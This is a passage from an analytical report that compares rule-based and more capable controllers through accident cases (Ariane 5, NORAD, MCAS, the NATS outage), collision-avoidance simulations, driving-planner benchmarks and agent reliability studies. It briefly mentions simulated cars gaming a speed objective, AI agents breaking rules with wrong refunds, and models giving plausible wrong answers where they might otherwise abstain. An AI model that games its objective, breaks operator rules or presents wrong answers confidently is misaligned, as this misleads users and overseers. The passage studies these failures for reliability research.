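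The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off, adding trajectory data to specifications and tests, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimate. It also criticised a wider habit of designing only for random hardware faults, which an identical spare can sensibly address. It argued that engineers should treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

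### The NORAD false alarms

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, had two different kinds of false alarm within seven months. In the first, on 9 November 1979, its displays showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD was also using its live warning computers for tests, and data from a simulated attack had got into them and been processed as real. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that four months of testing had not reproduced the exact failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

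The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. Early on 3 June, the displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles on their way from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and bomber crews soon started their engines. Staff at NORAD could not see the problem because they had no display of the messages their own system was sending.

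Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), they decided this because the satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. Three days later, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault, the chip failed again and the crews went back to their aircraft.

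NORAD then changed the format of its line checks, added error checks to outgoing messages and installed a display of those messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' own data before alerting crews. A separate $16 million test centre meant that software was no longer tested on the live system. GAO reported in its 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false events continued despite these changes. Scott Sagan, whose work on nuclear near misses supported the theory of normal accidents, argued that the outcome could have been worse if one of the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

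### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If the angle passed a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees to bring the nose down. The aircraft had an angle sensor on each side, but MCAS read only one on any flight. If the pilots used their electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and acted again if the reading was still high.

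On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The day before, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault, cut the electric power to the tail trim, and continued to their destination.

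An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, after one angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. The crew cut power to the electric trim, but the aircraft was already flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the manual trim wheel. When the electric trim came back on, the flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down again.

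Boeing expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault as a familiar type of trim failure and respond within seconds. But pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and the bad sensor also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed displays show different speeds, so crews had to handle several apparent emergencies at once. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

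American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and switches off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

### The UK air traffic outage

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a computer at NATS, the company that controls most of Britain's airspace, received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, commissioned, describes how the software tried to extract the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had already added waypoints to the airline's plan. The software searched this longer list for the point where the aircraft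 would leave UK airspace, and accepted a point only if it also appeared in the airline's original plan.

The first two candidates did not appear in the original plan. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The plan contained a DVL, but it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain. The software therefore computed a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself to keep bad data from reaching the controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too, so both were down within about 20 seconds.

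Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so. Engineers took six hours to restore automatic processing. The outage affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but it did not directly cause any safety incident. The design was fail-safe, meaning that a failure led to a safe state.

The aviation industry knows well that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another. NATS found that its requirements had included logic that would have handled the case, but the manufacturer had accidentally left it out of the code. The error log did not identify the flight plan responsible, so engineers could not remove it from the queue. NATS soon added a filter to block similar plans, and an update to the software followed within three weeks.

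### Missing checks and identical backups

Each of these systems failed when a rule was applied in conditions that its designers had not imagined or had ruled out. Nobody at AECL seems to have considered how quickly an experienced operator could correct a typing error. Ariane's engineers did consider large values, but they did so for Ariane 4 rather than Ariane 5.

Three of the systems had the information to catch their errors but did not cross-check it. The Therac-25's computer controlled both the beam strength and the turntable, and apparently no part of the program checked that they matched. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, and Strategic Air Command received data directly from the satellites and the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, as well as from NORAD.

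The other two systems did detect something wrong, and the harm came from how they responded. Ariane's navigation unit and the British flight-plan computer both shut down because of one bad value. This delayed flights in Britain, but it destroyed the rocket, which had no safe state to fall back to. A narrower response would have been enough in both cases. Ariane's alignment function had no purpose after lift-off, so the unit could have abandoned that calculation and continued to navigate. Staff at NATS already dealt by hand with the few plans that the software normally rejected, and could have dealt with one more. Shutting down had the effect of rejecting every plan, although NATS argued that the system could not safely reject a plan without a clear understanding of what that might do.

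Identical backups gave no protection in either case, because a software fault is a common cause of failure in every copy. The protections that worked, such as the Therac-20's circuits and the direct feeds from the missile sensors, were different in kind from the software that failed. How far designers can rely on such backups is a separate question.

### Would a more capable controller have coped?

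Simple rules take no account of context beyond their inputs, but a more intelligent controller would not necessarily have done better. People were the most capable controllers present in most of these cases, and their record is mixed. The officers at the command posts identified a false attack within minutes, and one Lion Air crew worked out how to keep flying. Two other crews did not regain control, and the operator in Tyler pressed "proceed". The officers could check the false numbers against independent sensor data. The operator had a cryptic code and an incorrect dose reading, and that day the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so a more capable machine with the same inputs might have made the same decision.

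A more capable controller could have helped most with MCAS. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and switches off when they disagree, because the comparison cannot show which one is wrong. A program that also estimated the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed, pitch and rate of climb might have identified the bad sensor and kept MCAS available. A planner that used geography would also have handled the Devil's Lake case, but so would a rule that picks whichever DVL is nearer to the previous waypoint.

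Extra capability would have done little to prevent the Ariane 5 and Therac-25 failures. A more sophisticated navigation program still has to convert numbers between formats, and a program with more concurrent tasks has more chances for a race condition. Discounting implausible data is also risky, because a controller that is good at dismissing odd readings could dismiss a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

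Ordinary engineering of the same simple systems would probably have prevented all five failures. A critic could object that this is hindsight, because a missing check is easy to name once an accident has revealed it. NATS makes a similar point, noting that its failure required a combination of six attributes in one flight plan and that nobody can test every combination.

The objection is weaker for protections that do not depend on predicting the fault. A circuit that cuts off an excessive beam works whether the cause is a race condition, an overflow or a broken switch. In September 1985, before either accident in Tyler, an independent consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable. An AECL manager later said that the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima, which came from a different fault, but AECL had not yet installed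 them. In 1985 AECL had instead repaired the switch it presumed was the cause, and the overdoses continued. Testing Ariane's unit with the new trajectory would also have exposed the problem without anyone guessing which variable would overflow.

### When every part works as specified

Leveson and Turner argue that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit a condition or mishandle a state of the system. They describe the Therac-25 as unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. When the requirements are flawed, every component can meet its specification while the whole system causes harm. Most of the remedies above assume instead that a component went wrong.

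Ariane 5 fits the argument well. The supplier built a unit that shut down on any error, as required by the specification, which did not include the rocket's new trajectory. MCAS fits too, since the software moved the tail when its input passed the threshold, and the Indonesian investigators found that its use of a single sensor had met the certification requirements. At NORAD a chip did break, but the failure could look like an attack only because the designers had given line checks the format of a warning. The British outage is the clearest counterexample, because the requirement was correct but the code was incomplete.

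Leveson and Turner argue that checking programs more carefully against their specifications would not prevent most computer-related accidents. They add that safety is a property of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a software fault, but only the Therac-25 hurt anybody. A long record of safe use in one machine is therefore weak evidence that software will be safe in another. Leveson and Turner think rewriting software from scratch may often be safer than reusing it, although new versions can introduce faults, as Airbus found in 2025 when it had to return many A320s to earlier software.

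They give no count to support the word "most", and "requirements error" could cover almost any failure, since someone could nearly always have written down the condition that the system mishandled. Their argument also doesn't favour capable controllers over simple ones, because someone still has to choose the goal of an optimiser or the training conditions of a neural network. The simulated cars that stopped on a slip road to raise the average speed were following a faulty requirement, as MCAS was.

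### What case reports cannot show

Accident reports explain how a failure happened but give little information about how often such failures happen. Calculating a rate requires a complete count of failures and a measure of use, such as hours of operation or number of treatments. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 over two years before its first serious accident. Leveson and Turner also cite a government study that found the US Food and Drug Administration heard about fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

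Before June 1980, NORAD did not record how often its own computers or communications equipment produced false data. Its spokesmen could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year. NORAD did count the conferences it held about alarms. In 1979 it held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, and 78 more about possible threats. Only four events led to a conference at the next level in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

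Even with a denominator, the failure rate depends on the unit used. The British flight-plan system had processed more than 15 million plans since September 2018 without causing a delay before it failed. One failure in 15 million plans is a very low rate per plan. The system had also been running for about 43,000 hours, so its hourly failure rate was about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly twice the lowest rate that Britain's Health and Safety Executive allows anyone to claim for an ordinary control system. With only one failure, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

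Investigators rarely write reports on successes, such as a flight on which software corrected a pilot's mistake. For years the Therac-20's blown fuses looked like a nuisance, though each one may have been a sign of a prevented overdose. Rule-based controllers have also been in service longer and in far greater numbers than learned ones, so they would have more famous accidents even if each were safer. Finding out which kind fails more often requires data on failures and use for both, such as accident rates per flight for successive generations of airliner.

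## Which did better when simple and capable controllers were compared?

Engineers have tested two kinds of airliner collision-avoidance system, one with hand-written rules and an optimised replacement, in the same simulated encounters. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment comparing simple and capable controllers. Researchers have compared planners for self-driving cars in much the same way. Accident records cover real use, but the older and newer controllers in those records were in different vehicles with different owners.

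### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Large airliners everywhere must carry a collision avoidance system, which for decades has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS locates nearby aircraft by radio and, if a collision looks likely, advises the pilots to climb, descend or level off.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) outlines the large collection of rules that make up the logic of TCAS. TCAS first extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines to estimate how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, it issues an advisory. To choose the advisory, it assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds with a quarter-g acceleration. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough.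 Many more rules deal with sensor noise, reversed advisories and encounters with several aircraft.

Pilots do not always respond as the designers of the rules assumed. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, one crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. The other crew obeyed their own advisory to descend. The rules did not allow the reversal of advisories that would have separated the aircraft, and the collision killed 71 people. Designers later modified the system for this situation.

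For the successor, ACAS X, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision, a small one to an advisory, and an extra one to reversing an advisory. A program then works out the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation and stores the results in a table.

The method is called dynamic programming. It divides the possible situations into as many as 10 million states, which describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and works backwards from the moment of a potential collision. The expected cost J of a state s is

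J(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

where c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′ one step later.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 1. In one state, a step before the potential collision, doing nothing leaves a 30% chance of a near collision, so the expected penalty is 3,000. Climbing cuts the chance to 2%, so the expected penalty is 1 + 200, and the program records "climb" and 201. In another state, the aircraft are further apart and doing nothing leaves a 1 in 20,000 chance. The expected penalty is 0.5, which is less than the penalty for an advisory, so the program records "no alert" and 0.5. It then moves back one step in time and uses 201 and 0.5 as the penalties for reaching those two states. The full calculation took about 10 minutes on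 a desktop computer in 2012 and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best action can be to wait and see which one ends up higher. Nobody wrote a rule for this, and TCAS doesn't wait in this situation.

The optimiser finishes computing a table of actions before the aircraft takes off. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation once a second, allowing for sensor error, and looks up the action in the table. The table does not change, so regulators can test the exact version the aircraft will use.

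### What the simulations found

The usual measure of safety here is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Kochenderfer and his co-authors reported a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS, a reduction of about 47%. A figure of 54% in the same article appears to be the ratio of the two risks rather than the reduction. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts. Most TCAS alerts in the United States occur during normal, safe operations. When two aircraft were deliberately flying level 500 feet apart, ACAS X issued 56% fewer alerts.

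ACAS X did worse on approaches to parallel runways, where it issued over a third more alerts than TCAS. The designers had not included these approaches in the model they gave the optimiser. They had also tuned the logic by hand over six rounds of testing, partly with models from their own laboratory, so the 2012 results are not an independent check.

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) is a better check. It compares ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, with the latest version of TCAS II, 7.1. The engineers ran both systems through 9 million encounters from a model built on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data. They looked mainly for measures on which the new system did worse.

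The risk ratio was about 4.9% for TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% for ACAS Xa. The simulated traffic would have had 3,835 near collisions with no system, so TCAS would leave about 190 and ACAS Xa about 140 to 160. ACAS Xa also cut advisories by about 60%. EUROCONTROL considers this indirectly important for safety, because frequent false alerts may lead pilots to ignore real ones.

Part of the gain came from better sensing. ACAS Xa can use the satellite-based positions that many aircraft broadcast. Its advantage was 24% when the other aircraft broadcast its position and 16% when it did not, so 16% is the better estimate of what the new logic achieves by itself. When one of the two pilots ignored the advisory, as happened at Überlingen, the advantage grew to about 47% with or without the broadcasts.

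TCAS still did better in a few cases. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, it was more effective when both aircraft had a system, although both systems were very good there. With the maximum permitted sensor noise and no broadcast positions, ACAS Xa's risk in that band was 39% higher than TCAS's. The engineers traced this to encounters in which one aircraft chases another vertically and a crew gets an ACAS Xa advisory to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude. ACAS Xa also issued advisories in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. The missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm from their absence.

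The logic was tested on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, while the software that tracks other aircraft was tested on data from only tens of thousands. This is a reason for caution about any replacement. Two recent bugs in TCAS units came from new tracking functions and took more than a year to find and fix.

EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) proposed letting aircraft in Europe use ACAS Xa, which the rules then prohibited. FlightGlobal reported that airlines would be free to choose either system. By April 2025, European rules recognised both, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). The ATM Master Plan, Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management, gives the end of 2025 for first operation and the end of 2035 for full operation. ACAS X has also entered American airspace, after what an article from the International Federation of Airworthiness describes as 15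 years of research and verification. The standard for a helicopter version was still a draft in March 2026, when EUROCAE published its *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026). Both kinds of logic will therefore be in use for years, which should eventually allow a comparison based on real flights.

### Planners for self-driving cars

In driving, a simple, mostly rule-based planner called PDM won the best-known contest, a 2023 competition that 25 teams entered. The competition used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan puts a planner in control of a car for 15 seconds at a time and scores it from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, keeping to speed limits and distance from danger. A collision that is the planner's fault usually reduces the score for that scenario to zero.

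PDM builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following the car in front:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s* the safe gap. The constant a sets how hard the car accelerates, and δ sets how smoothly it approaches its target speed. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car speeds up until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s*, the last term equals 1 and the car brakes.

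Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, added a little planning to this formula. Their planner, PDM, runs the formula at five target speeds and three positions in the lane, giving 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path for four seconds, assuming that everyone else keeps their current speed and direction, and picks the one with the best score. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, PDM brakes hard.

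On 1,118 test scenarios, the best learned planner scored 72 when traffic reacted to the car and 73 when traffic replayed its recorded movements. Plain IDM scored 77 and 76, and PDM scored 92 and 93. The competition entry also had a learned component, but it adjusted the predicted path only beyond two seconds, and the simulator uses the first two seconds to steer the car. The learned component improved the forecasting score, which was a third of the total, without changing the driving.

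The learned planners did badly partly because most had learned to predict where a human driver would go next, which turned out to conflict with driving well. A small network that Dauner and colleagues trained this way got the best forecasting score, 86, but only 54 for driving in reactive traffic. Each small error put the car somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where the next error was larger, until the car left the road.

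The test also suited PDM. PDM's scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's own. The simulator supplies a perfect map and the exact position of every object, and the reactive traffic follows IDM, the same formula that PDM uses. PDM cannot change lanes, but this barely lowered its score because attempts to change lanes on nuPlan often end in collisions. PDM also did not need to predict other drivers well. According to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025), perfect knowledge of their future movements raised its score only from 92.8 to 93.8.

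### Have learned planners overtaken it?

One has, at least on nuPlan's standard test. The table uses scores collected in *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026). PDM-Closed is PDM without the learned component. The last column shows scores on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual situations such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. The hybrids combine a learned planner with rules that check, refine or choose its paths.

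| Planner | Type | Standard test, reactive traffic | Unusual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned | 93.8 | not reported |
| FlowDrive* | Hybrid | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | Hybrid | 94.2 | 54.1 |

GIGAFLOW scores 1.7 points higher than PDM-Closed. Its developers trained it entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation, where it drove among copies of itself, and used none of nuPlan's data. CaRL, also trained by reinforcement learning, scores 90.6. Diffusion Planner and FlowDrive, which learned from recorded human driving, score well below both. This suggests that imitation was more of a handicap than learning itself. But GIGAFLOW is closed-source, so outsiders cannot easily check why it does well. *MDG* (2025), another learned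 planner, comes close to PDM-Closed without passing it, and *RAD-LAD* (2026) observes that many learned planners still struggle to match PDM-Closed's reliability.

PDM-Closed beats both purely learned planners that have a reported score on the unusual situations, even though the usual argument for learning is that it copes better with the unfamiliar. Le Large and colleagues compared it with the hybrid FlowDrive*, and the results varied by type of situation. PDM-Closed scored higher in dense traffic (62 against 39), but FlowDrive* did much better at overtaking parked vehicles (27 against 9) and avoiding jaywalkers (78 against 54). Both scored zero when they had to get around crashed cars. These figures are rough because each type had only ten scenarios. On the standard test, each planner caused 25 collisions in 1,118 scenarios.

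Scores also depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with cars that react more realistically, the scores of rule-based and hybrid planners fell.

Another objection is that tests with perfect maps and object positions favor rule-based planners. Look (2026) tested this in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, using UniAD, a neural network from 2023 that plans a path from camera images. Look kept the part of UniAD that interprets the images and replaced its planner with 16 different combinations of textbook methods. These drove through 436 scenarios in a simulator with realistic images. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Nine of the 16 replacements scored higher, with a best score of 41.8, and seven scored lower.

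Some of that lead may be luck, since the best of 16 attempts tends to look good. But the second-best planner used the same optimisation method and scored 41.0, and Look had not tuned any of them for this simulator. The advantage was largest with standing and oncoming cars. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. Against cars that suddenly steered towards it, the textbook planner had no advantage, because the forecasts it relied on did not include the swerve. UniAD is also old by now, and a learned model from 2026, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

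### Generations of airliner

Airliner accident records allow a real-world comparison, though a less controlled one. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, published in February 2026, sorts jets into four generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth, from 1988, adds fly-by-wire, in which the pilot's controls send signals to computers that direct the control surfaces. These computers provide envelope protection, which prevents the aircraft from exceeding limits such as its maximum safe angle of attack.

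Over the ten years to 2025, the fourth generation had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights and the third had 0.14. Over the ten years to 2024, the rates were 0.04 and 0.12. Airbus counts an accident as fatal if it kills or seriously injures anyone, including people on the ground.

The contrast is sharper for loss of control in flight, the type of accident that envelope protection is meant to prevent. In Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation*, the fourth generation's rate of fatal accidents of this type is 91% lower than the third's. That rate is averaged over each generation's whole history, so it partly compares the 1980s with later, safer decades. In the ten-year figures, which avoid this problem, the rate is 0.06 per million flights for the third generation, and the fourth had no such accidents. If fly-by-wire jets made only 100 million flights in those ten years (they made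 about 21 million in 2025 alone), the third generation's rate would have produced about six accidents, and the probability of seeing none would be about 1 in 400.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others. Third-generation jets are older on average, and many now carry cargo or fly for airlines with less money. The 2025 accidents in this group involved two old freighters and a regional jet that collided with a military helicopter near Washington, among others, and that collision had nothing to do with the type of flight controls. Counts of destroyed aircraft, where the gap is 0.44 to 0.10, are also biased because old aircraft are worth less, so insurers and owners write them off after damage they would repair on a new one.

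Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, give a rough estimate of how much envelope protection helped. The fourth generation's excursion rate is 60% lower, although fly-by-wire does less to prevent these accidents. If newer airframes, better airlines and safer decades explain that whole difference, they would also explain a 60% reduction in loss of control. Reaching the 91% reduction would then require cutting the remaining rate by about three-quarters, which envelope protection could plausibly account for. Airbus itself attributes a notable part of the industry's improvement to regulation, training and safety culture.

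Airbus has an interest in the result, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation, so the two MCAS crashes count against the older group. This is defensible because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire controls. But MCAS was a newer layer of automation, so a critic might count those crashes against the fourth generation.

Airbus also left out the Boeing 787 that crashed after take-off in June 2025, because investigators had not yet settled the cause. The crash killed 260 people, about three times as many as died in all the fatal accidents that the 2025 statistics include.

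Neither decision reverses the result. If each generation made at least 100 million flights in the decade, moving both MAX crashes to the fourth generation and adding the 787 would raise the fourth generation's rate to at most about 0.07 and lower the third generation's to no less than about 0.12. The gap would be much narrower, though, and a rate per flight counts a crash with 260 deaths the same as one with a single serious injury.

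### Automatic emergency braking

In 2017 Jessica Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without crash-prevention systems. Cars that only warned the driver hit the vehicle in front 27% less often than similar cars without the system, and cars that could also brake by themselves hit it 50% less often. Giving the system authority to brake made it more useful, at least for this one action.

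Newer versions of automatic braking seem to be somewhat better than older ones. In 2025 a partnership between carmakers and the US government reported that the system prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. These figures do not separate the effect of better software from that of better cameras and radar. Most new cars had the system by the later period, so the cars without it were an unusual comparison group.

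The benefit also depends heavily on conditions such as lighting. Cicchino found in 2022 that systems able to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27% overall, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night.

### What favours the simple controller

Looking ahead helped in nearly all these comparisons, whether or not the system used learning. PDM scored about 15 points higher than IDM by simulating 15 options before choosing one. PDM is rule-based, but it is more capable than IDM, the formula it builds on, so its win over learned planners does not show that the simplest software did best. Learning helped less consistently, and it helped most when developers trained the planner on the results of its own driving or combined it with explicit rules.

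The simple controllers did best when their assumptions about how others would behave were roughly true. Assuming a constant speed works for a parked car or steady traffic, and the TCAS rules work well if both pilots obey. These fixed assumptions fail when someone does something else, which is why ACAS X gained most over TCAS when a pilot ignored the advisory, and why textbook planners gained nothing against swerving cars. Optimised systems have the same weakness if their designers leave something out of the model, as happened with the parallel runways. A simple controller is therefore a strong candidate for a job with accurate inputs, a short time horizon and predictable surroundings, but a weaker one where people often behave unexpectedly.

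The capable systems that did well in service could also take only a few kinds of action. Automatic braking can slow a car but not steer it around an obstacle. ACAS Xa can only recommend a vertical manoeuvre to a pilot, which it selects using a table that engineers had years to examine. These results are good evidence for adding capability under such conditions, but much weaker evidence about an AI agent that can choose among thousands of actions and whose developers may replace its model several times a year.

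## Are more capable AI models more reliable?

Companies that run AI agents usually switch to a newer model because it scores higher on benchmarks. A benchmark score mainly measures capability. It is the share of tasks an agent completed, often in a single run, and doesn't show whether the agent would complete the same tasks again or what it would damage if it failed. On a fixed set of tasks, newer models are clearly more reliable than older ones, but only slightly more consistent. People also tend to give a better model harder work and more access.

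*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared smaller and larger models from three families on questions that ranged from trivial to very hard, including additions, anagrams and science problems. The larger models got more answers right, but they still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so no level of difficulty was free of errors. They also avoided fewer questions. Where an older model might have given no real answer, a newer one often gave a plausible wrong one, and human checkers frequently accepted it. "Less reliable" is a fair description only if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, which depends on the job. The models date from 2023 or earlier and were tested only on answering questions, not on taking actions.

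### Four measures for agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four properties from engineering standards for aircraft, reactors, cars and trains. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when someone repeats a task under identical conditions. It is robust if it still works when a tool fails, a date appears in a different format or a user words the request differently. It is predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded, and safe if it rarely breaks rules and causes little harm when it does.

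This is looser than the engineering definition of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the strict definition can't yet be applied to agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks an agent will face, or the limits of its operating conditions.

The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves searching the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service and can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Each agent did every task five times. The team switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words wherever the developer allowed it. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected faults into 20% of tool calls. After each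 task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

For a task that an agent completes in a share p of its runs, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. If it succeeds in four of the five, p is 0.8 and the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Three successes give 0.04. Now take two agents that are both 60% accurate. If one always solves the same 60% of tasks, it scores 1. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, it scores close to 0 over many runs, and its owner can't know in advance which customers will get the wrong refund. Five runs are few, however, and a task that is really a coin toss will score 0.2 on average, because five tosses rarely split evenly.

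Squaring makes the measure penalize small lapses heavily, but the original formula penalized them even more. It gave zero to any task whose attempts did not all have the same outcome, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it for the final paper.

### What improved and what barely did

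Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where an agent has a limited set of actions, and hardly at all on GAIA's open-ended tasks. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced, but no more reliable.

The table below compares the agents by accuracy instead of release date. It averages the tracker's scores for the five most and five least accurate of the 15 agents. All the scores except accuracy run from 0 to 1.

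| Measure | Five most accurate | Five least accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77% | 33% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Consistency of cost and effort | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Calibration | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The more accurate agents do better on every line, so capability and reliability are not at odds here. But most of the differences are small, given that these agents complete more than twice as many tasks. An agent would get an outcome consistency of 0.81 if one of its five runs differed from the others on 30% of the tasks and all five agreed on the rest. Consistent failure also raises the score, which makes weak agents look better. The least accurate agent completes only 17% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of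 0.80 is higher than that of ten others.

Calibration improved most. A calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Some of this gain may come from higher accuracy alone, since an agent that always reports 90% confidence will look better calibrated as its accuracy approaches 90%, even if it gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes. Going from 33% to 77% accuracy would raise such an agent's score from about 0.43 to 0.87, which is close to what the table shows. Higher accuracy can't explain the whole gain, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. On τ-bench, however, every agent was still badly overconfident.

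An agent's owner usually wants to know which answers to check. The relevant score is the chance that the agent was more confident in a success than in a failure, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best five agents average 0.67. On GAIA, some of the newest models did worse than older ones. On τ-bench, this score has generally risen, but for most models, accepting only the most confident answers would have been no better than accepting answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

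The improvement in following rules is more convincing. The five least accurate models broke a rule in about 15% of tasks, compared with about 3% for the five most accurate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation throughout.

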